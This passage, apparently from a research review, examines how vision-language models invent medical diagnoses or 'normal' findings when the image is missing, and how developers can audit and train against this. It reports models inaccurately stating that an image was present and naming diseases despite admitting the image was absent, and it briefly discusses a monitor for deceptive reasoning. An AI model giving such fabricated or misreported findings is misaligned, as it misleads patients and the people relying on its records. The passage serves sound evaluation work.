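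A model that names a disease without an image makes an error, even if it relies on accurate base rates. For a 65-year-old white man with a mole, those rates would still make melanoma unlikely, and they would describe men like him rather than his particular mole. A reply that presents melanoma as a finding from a picture misleads him about the evidence, even if he turns out to have the disease.

### False reassurance and findings that travel

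A false alarm usually leads to another test, which can correct it, but false reassurance often leads to no further testing. A patient who reads that a chest film is clear may cancel an appointment, and nobody will find out that the model never received the film. The harm of defaulting to "normal" is therefore easy to underestimate, especially since that default is correct for most patients.

Defaults that follow race can also falsely reassure people who have a serious disease. GPT-5.4 most often named melanoma for older white patients but a harmless growth for older Black patients. This difference is in the same direction as the overall rates. In SEER figures for 2005 to 2009, skin cancers other than the two most common types occurred in 34.5 of every 100,000 white men a year and 2.2 of every 100,000 Black men.

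But one kind of melanoma, which grows on the palms, on the soles and under the nails, is nearly as common in Black people as in white people. *Acral lentiginous melanoma incidence by sex, race, ethnicity, and stage* reports yearly rates of 1.8 and 2.3 per million, respectively. If the mole was on the sole of a foot, which the missing photograph would have shown, the patient's race would be little help in estimating the chance of this cancer.

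A default can do more damage when it passes into a medical record or another program, because the words that might have warned a reader can get lost. Vohra's form had separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. Claude diagnosed melanoma in the older white man in 94 runs, and in 62 of those the reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing. A program that read only the diagnosis field would have received a melanoma diagnosis from all 94 runs, including the 62 that someone checking only the reasoning would have counted as refusals.

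In all 100 runs for this patient, including the 6 with no diagnosis, Claude also entered "true" in the field for whether an image was present. A program that checked this field before accepting the diagnosis would have found nothing wrong.

The next program may then treat the invented finding as a real one. Suppose 5% of patients have the disease, and the program uses the accuracy figures from the cost example, 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. An invented "disease" would raise its estimate of the chance that the patient has the disease from 5% to 32%, and an invented "normal" would lower it to 0.6%. The correct estimate is still 5% in both cases, because nobody has looked at the patient's image.

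## How can developers measure a default?

Developers can measure a default by asking a model the same question many times without the evidence and counting the answers. That count doesn't show how much the default affects answers when the evidence is there, so developers also have to change the evidence and see whether the answers change with it. A model's accuracy and confidence can look good even when it has a default that affects its answers both with and without the evidence.

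### An audit procedure

Some developers already test for missing input. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes part of the system card, a kind of safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested the model on 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and on another 500 that called for tools it did not have. The company reports how often the model invented nothing, which is useful but does not show what the model invented the rest of the time.

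An overall score can hide a change in how a model handles missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 health conversations. On the Consensus version of HealthBench, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6%, compared with 94.5% for GPT-5.2. But OpenAI lists "poorer context-seeking when information may be missing" among the new model's main weaknesses.

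A fuller audit could have seven steps:

1. List the ways evidence can go missing in the product, such as a failed upload or a template that goes out with a placeholder still in it, and test each one separately.
2. Use the product's own instructions, labels, output format and settings. Do not tell the model that the image is missing or ask it to guess, since that can change the answer.
3. Choose a reference population, and find its disease rate, before seeing any results.
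4. Run each prompt at least 100 times, and more often if the model usually abstains.
5. Vary the patient's age, sex and race and the word for the thing in the picture. Then reword the prompt without changing its meaning, to see how much the answers move for no good reason.
6. Save the whole reply, including every field that other software reads.
7. Run the same prompts with the evidence attached, to check for false abstention.

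Much of this follows Vohra's experiment with patient descriptions, which also shows how easily test settings can differ from a finished product's. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used a medium amount of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 used none, because Anthropic's software turns reasoning off when a model has to fill in a form. A hospital that used Claude without the form might see a different default.

One line of instructions can double the measured rate. When Ahmed and colleagues told the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. *Detect Before You Leap* used a similar instruction, asking for the option letter only, and then had a judge look for signs that the model had noticed the problem, even though a single letter cannot contain any. The test is still right for a product that demands one-letter answers, but its result is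 weak evidence about a product that lets the model explain itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks a model about a missing scan 200 times. The model abstains in 90 runs, reports a normal scan in 30 and names a disease in 80. At the clinic that will use the model, 5% of patients who get this scan have a disease.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions, as a share of all runs | 45% (90 of 200) | 38–52% |
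| Disease, as a share of the diagnoses given | 73% (80 of 110) | 64–80% |
| Disease among the clinic's patients | 5% | |

("Normal" counts as a diagnosis here. The intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for shares.)

Even the low end of the interval, 64%, is far above 5%, so random variation between runs cannot explain the gap. The odds of disease in the model's answers are about 50 times the odds in the clinic's figures, though the answers may exaggerate how far the model's prior leans towards disease.

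The developer should report the abstention rate and the mix of diagnoses separately, because a single figure, such as the share of all runs that name a particular disease, combines the two. The table compares model A, from the example, with two others.

| Model | Abstains | Normal | Disease | Disease, share of all runs | Disease, share of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 80 | 40% | 73% |
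| B | 0 | 120 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 145 | 15 | 40 | 20% | 73% |

A and B name a disease equally often, but A leans toward disease and B toward health. If C were an update of A, the update would have cut the rate of disease answers from 40% to 20% only by making the model abstain more. It would not have corrected the lean, because a user who gets a diagnosis from C is as likely to be told of a disease as one who gets a diagnosis from A.

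The mix of diagnoses is not enough by itself either. A model that abstained 199 times and named a disease once would have a mix of 100% disease, but it would rarely mislead anyone. Frequent abstention also makes the mix harder to measure, because it leaves fewer diagnoses to count. C's 55 diagnoses give an interval of 60–83%. For one of Vohra's patients, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only three diagnoses in 100 runs, all of them sarcoidosis, so the true share of sarcoidosis among its diagnoses could be anywhere from about 44% to 100%.

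These intervals account only for random variation between repeated runs of one prompt. If the 200 runs were instead ten wordings with 20 runs each, runs of the same wording would resemble one another, and the formula would give too narrow an interval. Resampling whole groups instead of single answers corrects this. Ahmed and colleagues resampled the four versions of each question together, and Lotfinia and colleagues did the same with all the questions about one patient.

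The choice of reference population can matter more than the statistics. A default of 73% disease would look reasonable at a referral centre where 70% of patients are ill. For a public chatbot, nobody may know how many of the people who send in a certain kind of picture have the disease. The developer can then work out how common the disease would have to be for the default to be fair. In the example, about two-thirds of the people who ask would need to have it, and a doctor could probably rule that out without a survey.

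### Comparing the answers to two prompts

Vohra measured the effect of a patient description with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of answers. Let *P* and *Q* be the share of each answer under two prompts, and let *M* be the average of *P* and *Q*. Then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over all the possible answers, including abstention, and an answer with a share of zero adds nothing.

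For example, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained in 100% of runs when asked about the missing mole without a description. For the 65-year-old white man, it abstained in 6% and named melanoma in 94%. The average of the two distributions is 53% abstention and 47% melanoma.

- The sum for the prompt without a description is 1 × log₂(1/0.53) = 0.916.
- The sum for the prompt with the description is 0.06 × log₂(0.06/0.53) + 0.94 × log₂(0.94/0.47) = −0.189 + 0.940 = 0.751.

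Half of each gives a total of 0.834, which is Vohra's figure. Its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.93.

Because abstention counts as an answer, the divergence can rise just because a model abstains more or less often. It is 0.057 between models A and C, although their diagnoses have the same mix. Developers can check for this by recalculating the divergence for the diagnoses alone. When Vohra did this for GPT-5.4's chest X-ray answers about a young Black man, the divergence from the prompt without a description rose from 0.59 to 1.00, which means the two sets had no diagnosis in common. The description had changed which disease the model named, though the prompt without a description had yielded only 11 diagnoses to compare.

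A model can have a divergence of zero and still give wrong answers. A model that diagnosed melanoma in every patient, whatever the description, would score zero in each comparison. The measure only detects differences between prompts, so developers also need the disease rates of the reference population to judge whether the answers are accurate.

Some divergence is also noise. Two batches of 100 runs of the same prompt, with answers spread evenly over ten diagnoses, will diverge by roughly 0.03 by chance. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning adds more, so Vohra also ran paraphrases. The largest divergence between paraphrases is the paraphrase noise floor. Developers can attribute a change in the answers to a patient description only if the divergence is well above this floor.

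| Model | Effect of the patient description | Paraphrase noise floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.834 | 0.079 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.590 | 0.043 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.015 | 3.0 |

The ratio can mislead when both numbers are small. For Gemini, the description had three times the effect of a paraphrase, but its effect was still less than half of 0.10, the threshold Vohra had set in advance for a notable effect. The table also shows each model's most affected prompt, or one of its most affected, rather than its typical behaviour.

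A badly chosen floor is useless for comparison. Vohra had planned to paraphrase Claude's chest X-ray prompt without a description, but Claude abstained every time under all the versions. This gave a floor of zero, against which any effect would have looked infinitely large. Vohra then paraphrased the prompts that had drawn the most diagnoses, and developers would do well to start with prompts like these.

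Swapping "mole" for "lesion" removed Claude's melanoma diagnoses entirely, so developers should not count its effect as part of the noise floor. They should separately test each noun that users are likely to type, and each word that users are likely to use to describe people. For example, GPT-5.4's leading brain diagnosis for a young "brown" man was a parasitic infection, which may reflect an association with Latin America. Vohra suggests repeating the test with "Latino", "South Asian" and "Middle Eastern".

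### Recording the text and the diagnosis separately

An audit has to assess the text and the diagnosis field separately, because a model can acknowledge in the text that the image is missing and still enter a disease in the field. Claude did this in 62 of its 94 melanoma diagnoses for the older white man. Vohra took the prompt that most often produced a diagnosis from each model and sorted the replies by both criteria.

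| Prompt (100 runs each) | Diagnosis, and text admits the image is missing | Diagnosis, and text does not admit it | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, mole, white man, 65 | 62 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, chest X-ray, Black man, 32 | 0 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chest X-ray, Black woman, 32 | 0 | 3 | 97 |

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, reading the text gives the same abstention rate as reading the diagnosis field. For Claude, the rate is 68% from the text and 6% from the field. A developer who tested a text-only check on GPT-5.4 alone would not have learned that it fails on Claude.

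Asking on the form whether an image was present did not help with any of the models. None of the 11,700 replies combined a diagnosis with the answer that no image was present.

Developers also need to decide how to classify hedged entries before they start counting. For example, Claude filled one diagnosis field with "suspicious pigmented lesion concerning for melanoma, pending dermoscopy". Vohra assigned entries to diseases by matching them against a list of names. Anyone can repeat this method exactly, but it counts a hedged entry the same as an unqualified "melanoma". A program that reads the field may do the same.

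### Swapping one patient's image for another's

Removing the image shows the model's default, but not whether the model relies on it when an image is present. Ben-Levi and colleagues point out that a single reply can't show this either, because an answer produced without using the image can look just like one based on it.

Comparing answers with and without the image is not enough either. Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64% of its correct answers when Lotfinia and colleagues removed the radiograph, but this doesn't show that it seldom needed one. Without a radiograph it mostly answers "no", so it keeps most of its correct "no" answers whether or not it had used the image to reach them.

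Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the overall distribution of answers with and without images. They reason that a system whose outputs barely change is not using its input. This comparison can also fail. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a model reads every scan perfectly. If it also names the disease in 5% of runs without a scan, the two distributions are identical, even though the model uses every patient's scan.

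Lotfinia and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping the question fixed and changing the patient. They start with a question that the system answered correctly, such as whether pneumonia is present. Then they make two swaps:

- In the same-label swap, another patient's radiograph replaces the original, and the right answer stays the same. If the original showed pneumonia, so does the new one.
- In the opposite-label swap, the new radiograph reverses the right answer.

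A system that read its input perfectly would change none of its answers after a same-label swap and all of them after an opposite-label swap. One that always gave its default would never change its answers, and one that changed its answers at random would change about as many after either swap. The useful measure is therefore the difference between the two rates of change.

| System | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label | Difference (points) |
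|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma sometimes declined to answer, and its difference covers only the questions it answered after both swaps.)

The difference equals Youden's index for the replacement images. An unchanged answer is correct after a same-label swap, and a changed answer is correct after an opposite-label swap. Each question has one replacement image with the finding and one without it, so the two rates of correct answers sum to sensitivity plus specificity. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero regardless of how many of the original films showed disease, whereas its plain accuracy would depend on that number.

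The four systems at the top of the table clearly use the image, but when the swap reversed the right answer, they still repeated roughly half of the answers that had been correct before. Some of these repeated answers may be defaults and others misreadings of the new film, and the swap doesn't show which are which.

An average over findings can hide serious weaknesses in individual ones. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the four systems changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. But on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed fewer than 6%, which means they hardly respond to the image when asked about that finding.

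The swap shows that the answers depend on some difference between the two groups of films, but that difference may not be the disease. For example, sicker patients more often have tubes in the picture or have their films taken in bed with a portable machine. When the researchers kept only replacements taken from the same angle as the original, the differences for the four systems shrank to between 16 and 34 points. On a second hospital collection, CheXpert, every system fell into the same group as before.

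Lotfinia and colleagues tested reliance on the disease more directly by blacking out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 6% and 34% of the four systems' correct answers. Blacking out an equal area in a far corner changed between 1% and 10%. RAD-DINO did best in the swaps but changed the fewest answers in this test, so it may use evidence outside the marked region.

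It is unclear what a good score on this test would be. When two radiologists read 100 of the films under the same conditions, covering the region changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's, since a reader can often infer the finding from the rest of the film. The marks are also uncertain. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main site of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. The swaps require a label for each image but no marks, so they are more practical for most developers.

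### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A model can score well on questions about images without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six widely used question sets, with and without the images. They calculated a "mirage score" by dividing a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual question sets, with the medical sets at the upper end.

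The mirage score does not correct for guessing. VQA-RAD's test questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get half of them right on average. A model that scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 71%. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions. The model got 335 of 1,042 right without images, or 32%, and 68.8% with them, a gain of 37 points.

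The general finding does hold elsewhere, including in a comparison that accounts for chance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on five sets of questions about tissue slides in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* Random guessing would score 32.2% on average. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.5% without the slides and 76.0% with them, and GPT-5.4 scored 46.9% without them and 68.1% with them.

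A model's accuracy can rise while the image contributes less to it. Patho-R1-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in pathology. On one question set, when both models were given the slides, it was 11.5 points more accurate than the original. Without the slides, it was 17.3 points more accurate. The slides therefore added 5.8 points less to its accuracy than to the original model's. A developer who tracked only accuracy with slides would have concluded that the model had become better at reading them.

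The most extreme example is the text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions. It has only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Asadi and colleagues trained it on just 100,000 of the public questions. They found that some of its explanations were indistinguishable from those of models that were given the X-rays.

A model that always gives the same answer can outscore doctors too, if the test is unbalanced. Lotfinia and colleagues gave three radiologists 80 films, all of which showed the finding they were asked about. The radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers yes, scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 films, two of the radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and none of the AI systems scored above 73%. Balancing a test exposes a constant default, but it doesn't remove clues in the wording of the questions.

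### Removing questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to make existing tests depend more on images. Developers first run every model they want to compare without the images. They then delete each question that at least one of the models got right, and run all the models on the remaining questions with the images. (An optional extra step also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer.)

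| Question set | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The ranking of the models changed on two of the three sets, so the method can affect which model a buyer would choose. But the falls in accuracy make the models' vision look worse than it is, because B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on questions with five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of them, so B-Clean would delete about half of even a perfectly good test.

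The remaining questions are also unusual because every model answered them wrong without the images. A model that ignored the images and repeated its blind answers would therefore score 0%, not the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below that 20%, which suggests that it often kept its wrong default even when it had the images. The score is useful for measuring how well a model overcomes its own wrong guesses, but it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary images.

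Adding another model to the comparison changes which questions remain, so Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models outside it. Vohra points out that B-Clean also cannot detect when a model acknowledges that the image is missing but names a disease anyway.

Zhang and colleagues used a milder filter on 13,139 pathology questions. They deleted a question if two leading models both answered it correctly without the slide, or if at least three of five other models did. If the models guessed at random among four options, this rule would delete about 16% of questions, while B-Clean's rule with three models would delete 58%. But the milder rule also keeps more questions with real clues in the text. Pathologists then reviewed the 6,356 remaining questions and kept 1,500. This review was slower than an automatic filter, but it also removed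 slides too poor to read.

### Confidence and persistence

A model's confidence does not show whether it used the image. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked region of the image and separated the correct answers that changed from those that did not. Qwen3-VL-32B gave an average probability of 82% to the answers that changed and 94% to those that didn't. The other three systems that used the image showed the same pattern. A developer who trusted only the most confident answers would therefore tend to keep the ones that depended least on the marked region.

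*Conviction Without Evidence*, the study in which a false consensus overturned nearly every answer, also tested a challenge without any argument, in which the model was only asked whether it was sure and told to reconsider. The model changed 62.5% of its answers when it had the real image and 51.8% when it had a blank one, so its answers were, if anything, less stable when it had seen the evidence.

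The researchers then repeated the challenge for ten turns. Without an argument to follow, the model changed its answer 7.4 times on average, compared with 1.9 times under the false consensus. It changed its answer about six or seven times on questions it could answer from the text, and about ten times on the four questions that required the image, whether or not it had the image. The number of changes therefore depended on the kind of question, not on whether the model had the evidence. Four questions are very few, and the full comparison used only 56, but if frequent changes were a reliable enough sign of missing evidence to use in a clinic, a difference should have shown up.

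Challenging the model also did damage. Among questions that it normally got right, 100 answers had changed by the end, and 99 of those had gone from right to wrong. (It had little room to improve, since nearly all of the answers started out correct.)

The model's comments were no better as a safeguard, because it still answered confidently in 29 of the 35 cases where it mentioned the blank image.

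### Checking the automated judge

Audits with thousands of replies usually rely on another AI model to judge them, so the judge's mistakes affect the results. Ahmed and colleagues had two people label 420 replies without knowing which model had produced them or what the automated judges had decided, and a third person settled disagreements. They compared these labels with those from two automated judges. One was given a caption of the image the model had received, while the other received only the reply, like the judge that Asadi and colleagues used for Phantom-0.

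| | Judge with a caption | Judge with the reply only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real mirages that it flagged | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Share of flagged replies that were real mirages | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both judges caught nearly all the mirages but also flagged many replies that weren't mirages, so both overestimate the mirage rate. The captions were probably not the main problem, because the judge reached the same verdict on 97.9% of 12,000 replies when it had the images themselves.

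The measured mirage rate also depends on the judge. With a judge that had captions, the models' rates on invalid inputs ranged from 45% to 88%. The same models' rates ranged from 70% to 98% with a judge that had no captions, which also counts accurate descriptions of the wrong image as mirages.

A judge is a diagnostic test, so the share of its flags that are correct also depends on how common mirages are. Suppose a judge flags 95% of mirages and 15% of other replies.

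| True mirage rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flagged replies that are mirages |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 90% |
| 5% | 19% | 25% |

The judge's estimate is close to the true rate for a bad model but almost four times the true rate for a good one. This error matters most after a developer has fixed most of the problem, when a reported 19% might lead the developer to think the fix had largely failed.

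Developers who know both of the judge's error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the 15% false-flag rate, then dividing by 80%, the difference between 95% and 15%. A reported 19% becomes 4/80, or 5%. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new replies as on the ones people labelled. They may not be, because of the spectrum effect. A model that has learned to hedge may be harder to judge than one that invents findings boldly.

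Developers sometimes publish figures of this kind. For GPT-5, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of deception. On a set of labelled conversations, it caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of those it flagged were deceptive. The 84% might hold in ordinary use, but the 81% depends on how common deception was in the labelled set. In conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's replies. If deception was much more common in the labelled set than in real use, the share of false alarms among these flags will have been higher than the 19% in the labelled set.

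The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of the product's own replies, both flagged and unflagged, and repeat this after any change that makes mirages much rarer. Leaving out the unflagged replies, which developers are most tempted to skip, would cause verification bias because nobody would find the mirages the judge missed.

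## Can training teach a model to say the evidence is missing?

Training can teach a vision-language model to decline most questions whose image is blank or wrong, instead of inventing an answer as it did before. The training works best on blank images and worst on wrong images that resemble the right one. It also makes some models refuse good images. The strongest evidence comes from TIDE, a method from Ahmed and colleagues that adds examples with missing evidence to the training data. Correcting the ratio of sick to healthy patients in that data would not have the same effect.

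### Two stages of training

TIDE uses 3,000 training questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, scanned documents and video frames. In the contrast stage, the model learns to match each question with the right image. Each question has five candidate images: the right one, a wrong one from the same field, a wrong one from another field, and the right images for two other questions. The software measures how similar the question is to each candidate, on a scale from −1 to 1. It divides each similarity by 0.2, takes the exponential and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The loss is the negative log of the right image's share.

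Suppose the right image has a similarity of 0.5 and the other four have 0.1. The right image's share is e^2.5/(e^2.5 + 4e^0.5), or 65%, and the loss is 0.43. A model that could not tell the images apart would give each a share of 20% and have a loss of 1.61.

This stage adjusts only the projector, which converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Training at this stage does not use the answers, so the model does not learn how to reply when it has no suitable image.

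The declining stage teaches the model to say the evidence is missing. Each question now appears in four versions, which count equally. With the valid image, the target is the correct answer. With a black image, the target is a sentence declining to answer because the image is blank. The other two versions have a wrong image, one from the same field and one from another field, and their target is a sentence declining because the image does not show what the question asks about. This stage trains only a small set of weights added to the language model, and the training took about half an hour on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters.

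The design follows from the argument that ordinary training never shows a model what to do without valid evidence. But the theory supports the contrast stage less well than it supports the declining stage. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores images cannot be optimal under a contrast based on the probability of the right answer, but they use a contrast based on similarity. When they tried the version from the proof, mirages stayed near their original level, so the case for TIDE rests on its experimental results.

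### How far mirages fell

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten open models, some more than once, producing 15 trained versions. They tested each version on 1,000 new questions, again with four kinds of image. Before training, mirage rates on the invalid images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. Training lowered the rate for every version, to between 2.9% and 18.1%.

The automated judge overestimates mirages, but estimates based on human labels also show the improvement. For one trained version, the mirage rate fell from 39.4% to 11.8% by those estimates and from 44.8% to 13.9% by the judge's.

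The size of the improvement depended on the kind of image. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers trained four times.

| Image | Error counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

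All 15 trained versions had the fewest mirages on black images and the most on wrong images from the same field. A model can reject a black square, or a street sign in place of a tissue slide, without looking at any detail. Another patient's chest film is much harder to reject, because it may contain nothing that shows it belongs to someone else. Training can't fix that, so a hospital has to catch such mix-ups by checking the patient's identity.

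### Refusing good images

Such films also create a problem during training, because the model is trained to decline on the wrong chest film and answer on the right one, even if the two look equally suitable. A model that cannot tell them apart can only reduce its loss by declining some of the time on both. This may be one cause of false abstention, which varied greatly between training runs that differed only in random seed.

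| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mirages on invalid images | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
| Run 1 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| Run 2 | 5.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| Run 3 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Run 4 | 12.1% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

The runs with the fewest mirages also had the most refusals of valid images. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a version of InternVL3-8B that refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers should therefore not want to copy the result at the low end of the headline range.

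Most of the variation seems to come from how readily each version declines to answer, rather than from how well it recognizes bad images. Ahmed and colleagues took two of the Qwen versions and adjusted the probability of starting a refusal until both had the same rate of false abstention. This reduced the gap between their mirage rates from 8.1 percentage points to at most 2.7.

The trade-off in practice depends on how often images are invalid. Three-quarters of the images in the declining stage are invalid, but nearly all the images in a working clinic should be valid. Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 questions and 1% of the images are invalid, split evenly among the three kinds. Compared with the untrained model, run 1 would prevent about 31 mirages and wrongly refuse about 90 more valid images, while run 3 would prevent about 39 mirages and wrongly refuse about 2,200 more valid images.

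Training on a larger share of valid images might reduce false abstention. In a single run of the declining stage alone, false abstention fell from 22.2% to 15.0% when the weight of valid images was doubled, while mirages rose from 6.1% to 7.7%. Doubling the weight of the wrong images should have raised false abstention, but it fell even further, to 8.4%. Each mix was run only once, so chance differences between runs could explain both results.

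Some refusals of valid images are sensible. When the researchers heavily blurred the valid images, refusals rose from 29% to 63% for one trained version and from 10% to 27% for the untrained model. When they covered the central half of the image, refusals rose to 51% for the trained version and 19% for the untrained model. This test is the closest the study comes to testing a hidden lesion, but the covered area was not always the part the question was about.

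### Which examples made the difference

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples, using only the declining stage, and tested it on 500 questions.

| Training examples | All mirages | Black | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
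| Valid and black | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and wrong, same field | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Valid and wrong, other field | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid, plus general refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on valid examples alone more than doubled the rate of mirages, from 44.7% to 96.4%. Accuracy on valid images also rose, from 49.0% to 56.2%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen only an improvement. This is the most worrying result, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own correctly labelled scans is doing much the same thing.

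Part of the reason may be that most correct answers in training were only a word or an option letter, so the model may have learned to reply too briefly to mention a problem with the image. The instruction to answer directly, which doubled the original model's mirage rate, may have worked the same way. After the full method, that instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

Training with black images taught the model to decline only black images. Training with wrong images from the same field was more useful, because the model also learned to decline images from other fields. Training with images from other fields helped much less with wrong images from the same field.

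General refusal training did not reliably teach the model to decline when an image was invalid. The researchers kept the valid images but added questions that no still image could answer, such as who took the picture or what happened afterwards. These questions made up three-quarters of the training examples and had the same refusal sentence as their target. The model mostly learned to recognize that kind of question. In three document fields, where the test questions resembled the added ones, it still answered 37% to 42% of questions with invalid images. In the other seven fields, it answered at least 95%.

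The refusals probably did some good, even though the resulting mirage rate of 77.3% was higher than the original model's 44.7%, because training on the same valid examples without refusals had pushed the rate to 96.4%. Training on LRV-Instruction, a published set of examples that teaches models to reject false statements about a valid image, gave a similar rate of 73.9%. The fine-tuning experiments with trivia questions also suggest that refusal examples can help, since "I don't know" became the default answer to unfamiliar questions only when training paired it with such questions.

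Wrong images drawn at random from the training set worked about as well as the matched ones, with a mirage rate of 5.8%, so developers may not need to choose them carefully. Accuracy on valid images was 3.4 percentage points lower, though this comparison comes from one run.

The contrast stage may also be unnecessary. In one run, the full method had a mirage rate of 6.0% and false abstention of 29.2%, while the declining stage alone had 6.1% and 22.2%. The contrast stage alone raised the mirage rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%. The full method did slightly better than the declining stage alone on an outside question set, so the contrast stage may have some value, but most of the improvement comes from the declining examples.

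### New fields, new tests and larger models

The training carried over to fields it did not cover. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B ten times with the declining stage, leaving out a different field each time, and repeated this with three seeds. The mirage rate on the omitted field averaged 9.0%, compared with 45.0% for the original model and 8.5% for the full method trained on every field.

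Results in medicine were weaker than the average. Two of the ten fields consist of chest X-ray questions, so when one was left out of training, the model still trained on the other. Even so, the mirage rate in one of them fell only from 29.3% to 20.8%. For tissue slides, the mirage rate was low, but the model refused 59.3% of the valid images.

The outside question set, MMStar, covers many subjects, and every question requires its image. The mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy on valid images barely changed. But the invalid images were again either black or the wrong image, so the test shows that the training transfers to new subjects but doesn't show whether it transfers to other kinds of missing evidence. Nobody has reported how a TIDE-trained model handles an image with a lesion erased, where recent commercial models often still reported the lesion.

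A failed upload also differs from a black image because the model receives no picture at all. HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about illusions and edited figures, provides a little evidence on this case because it includes 178 questions asked without an image. The trained model declined 45% of them, and the original model declined none. Some of these questions may be answerable from general knowledge, so declining all of them would not be ideal.

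Training a model to decline can also change which way it leans when it does answer. On HallusionBench questions with an image, the original model answered yes 30% of the time, and the versions that had gone through the declining stage answered yes 55% to 67% of the time. The correct answer was yes for 43% of the questions. The study did not count which diseases appeared in the remaining mirages, so it is unknown whether training also changed their lean toward or away from disease.

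Larger models also benefited, though they started with fewer mirages. The 7B figures below are averages over four runs, and the others come from one run each.

| Qwen2.5-VL size | Mirages before | Mirages after | Wrong image, same field, after | False abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.0% | 9.4% | 24% | 14.8% |
| 32 billion | 38.6% | 10.5% | 28% | 6.5% |
| 72 billion | 28.1% | 10.1% | 26% | 4.6% |

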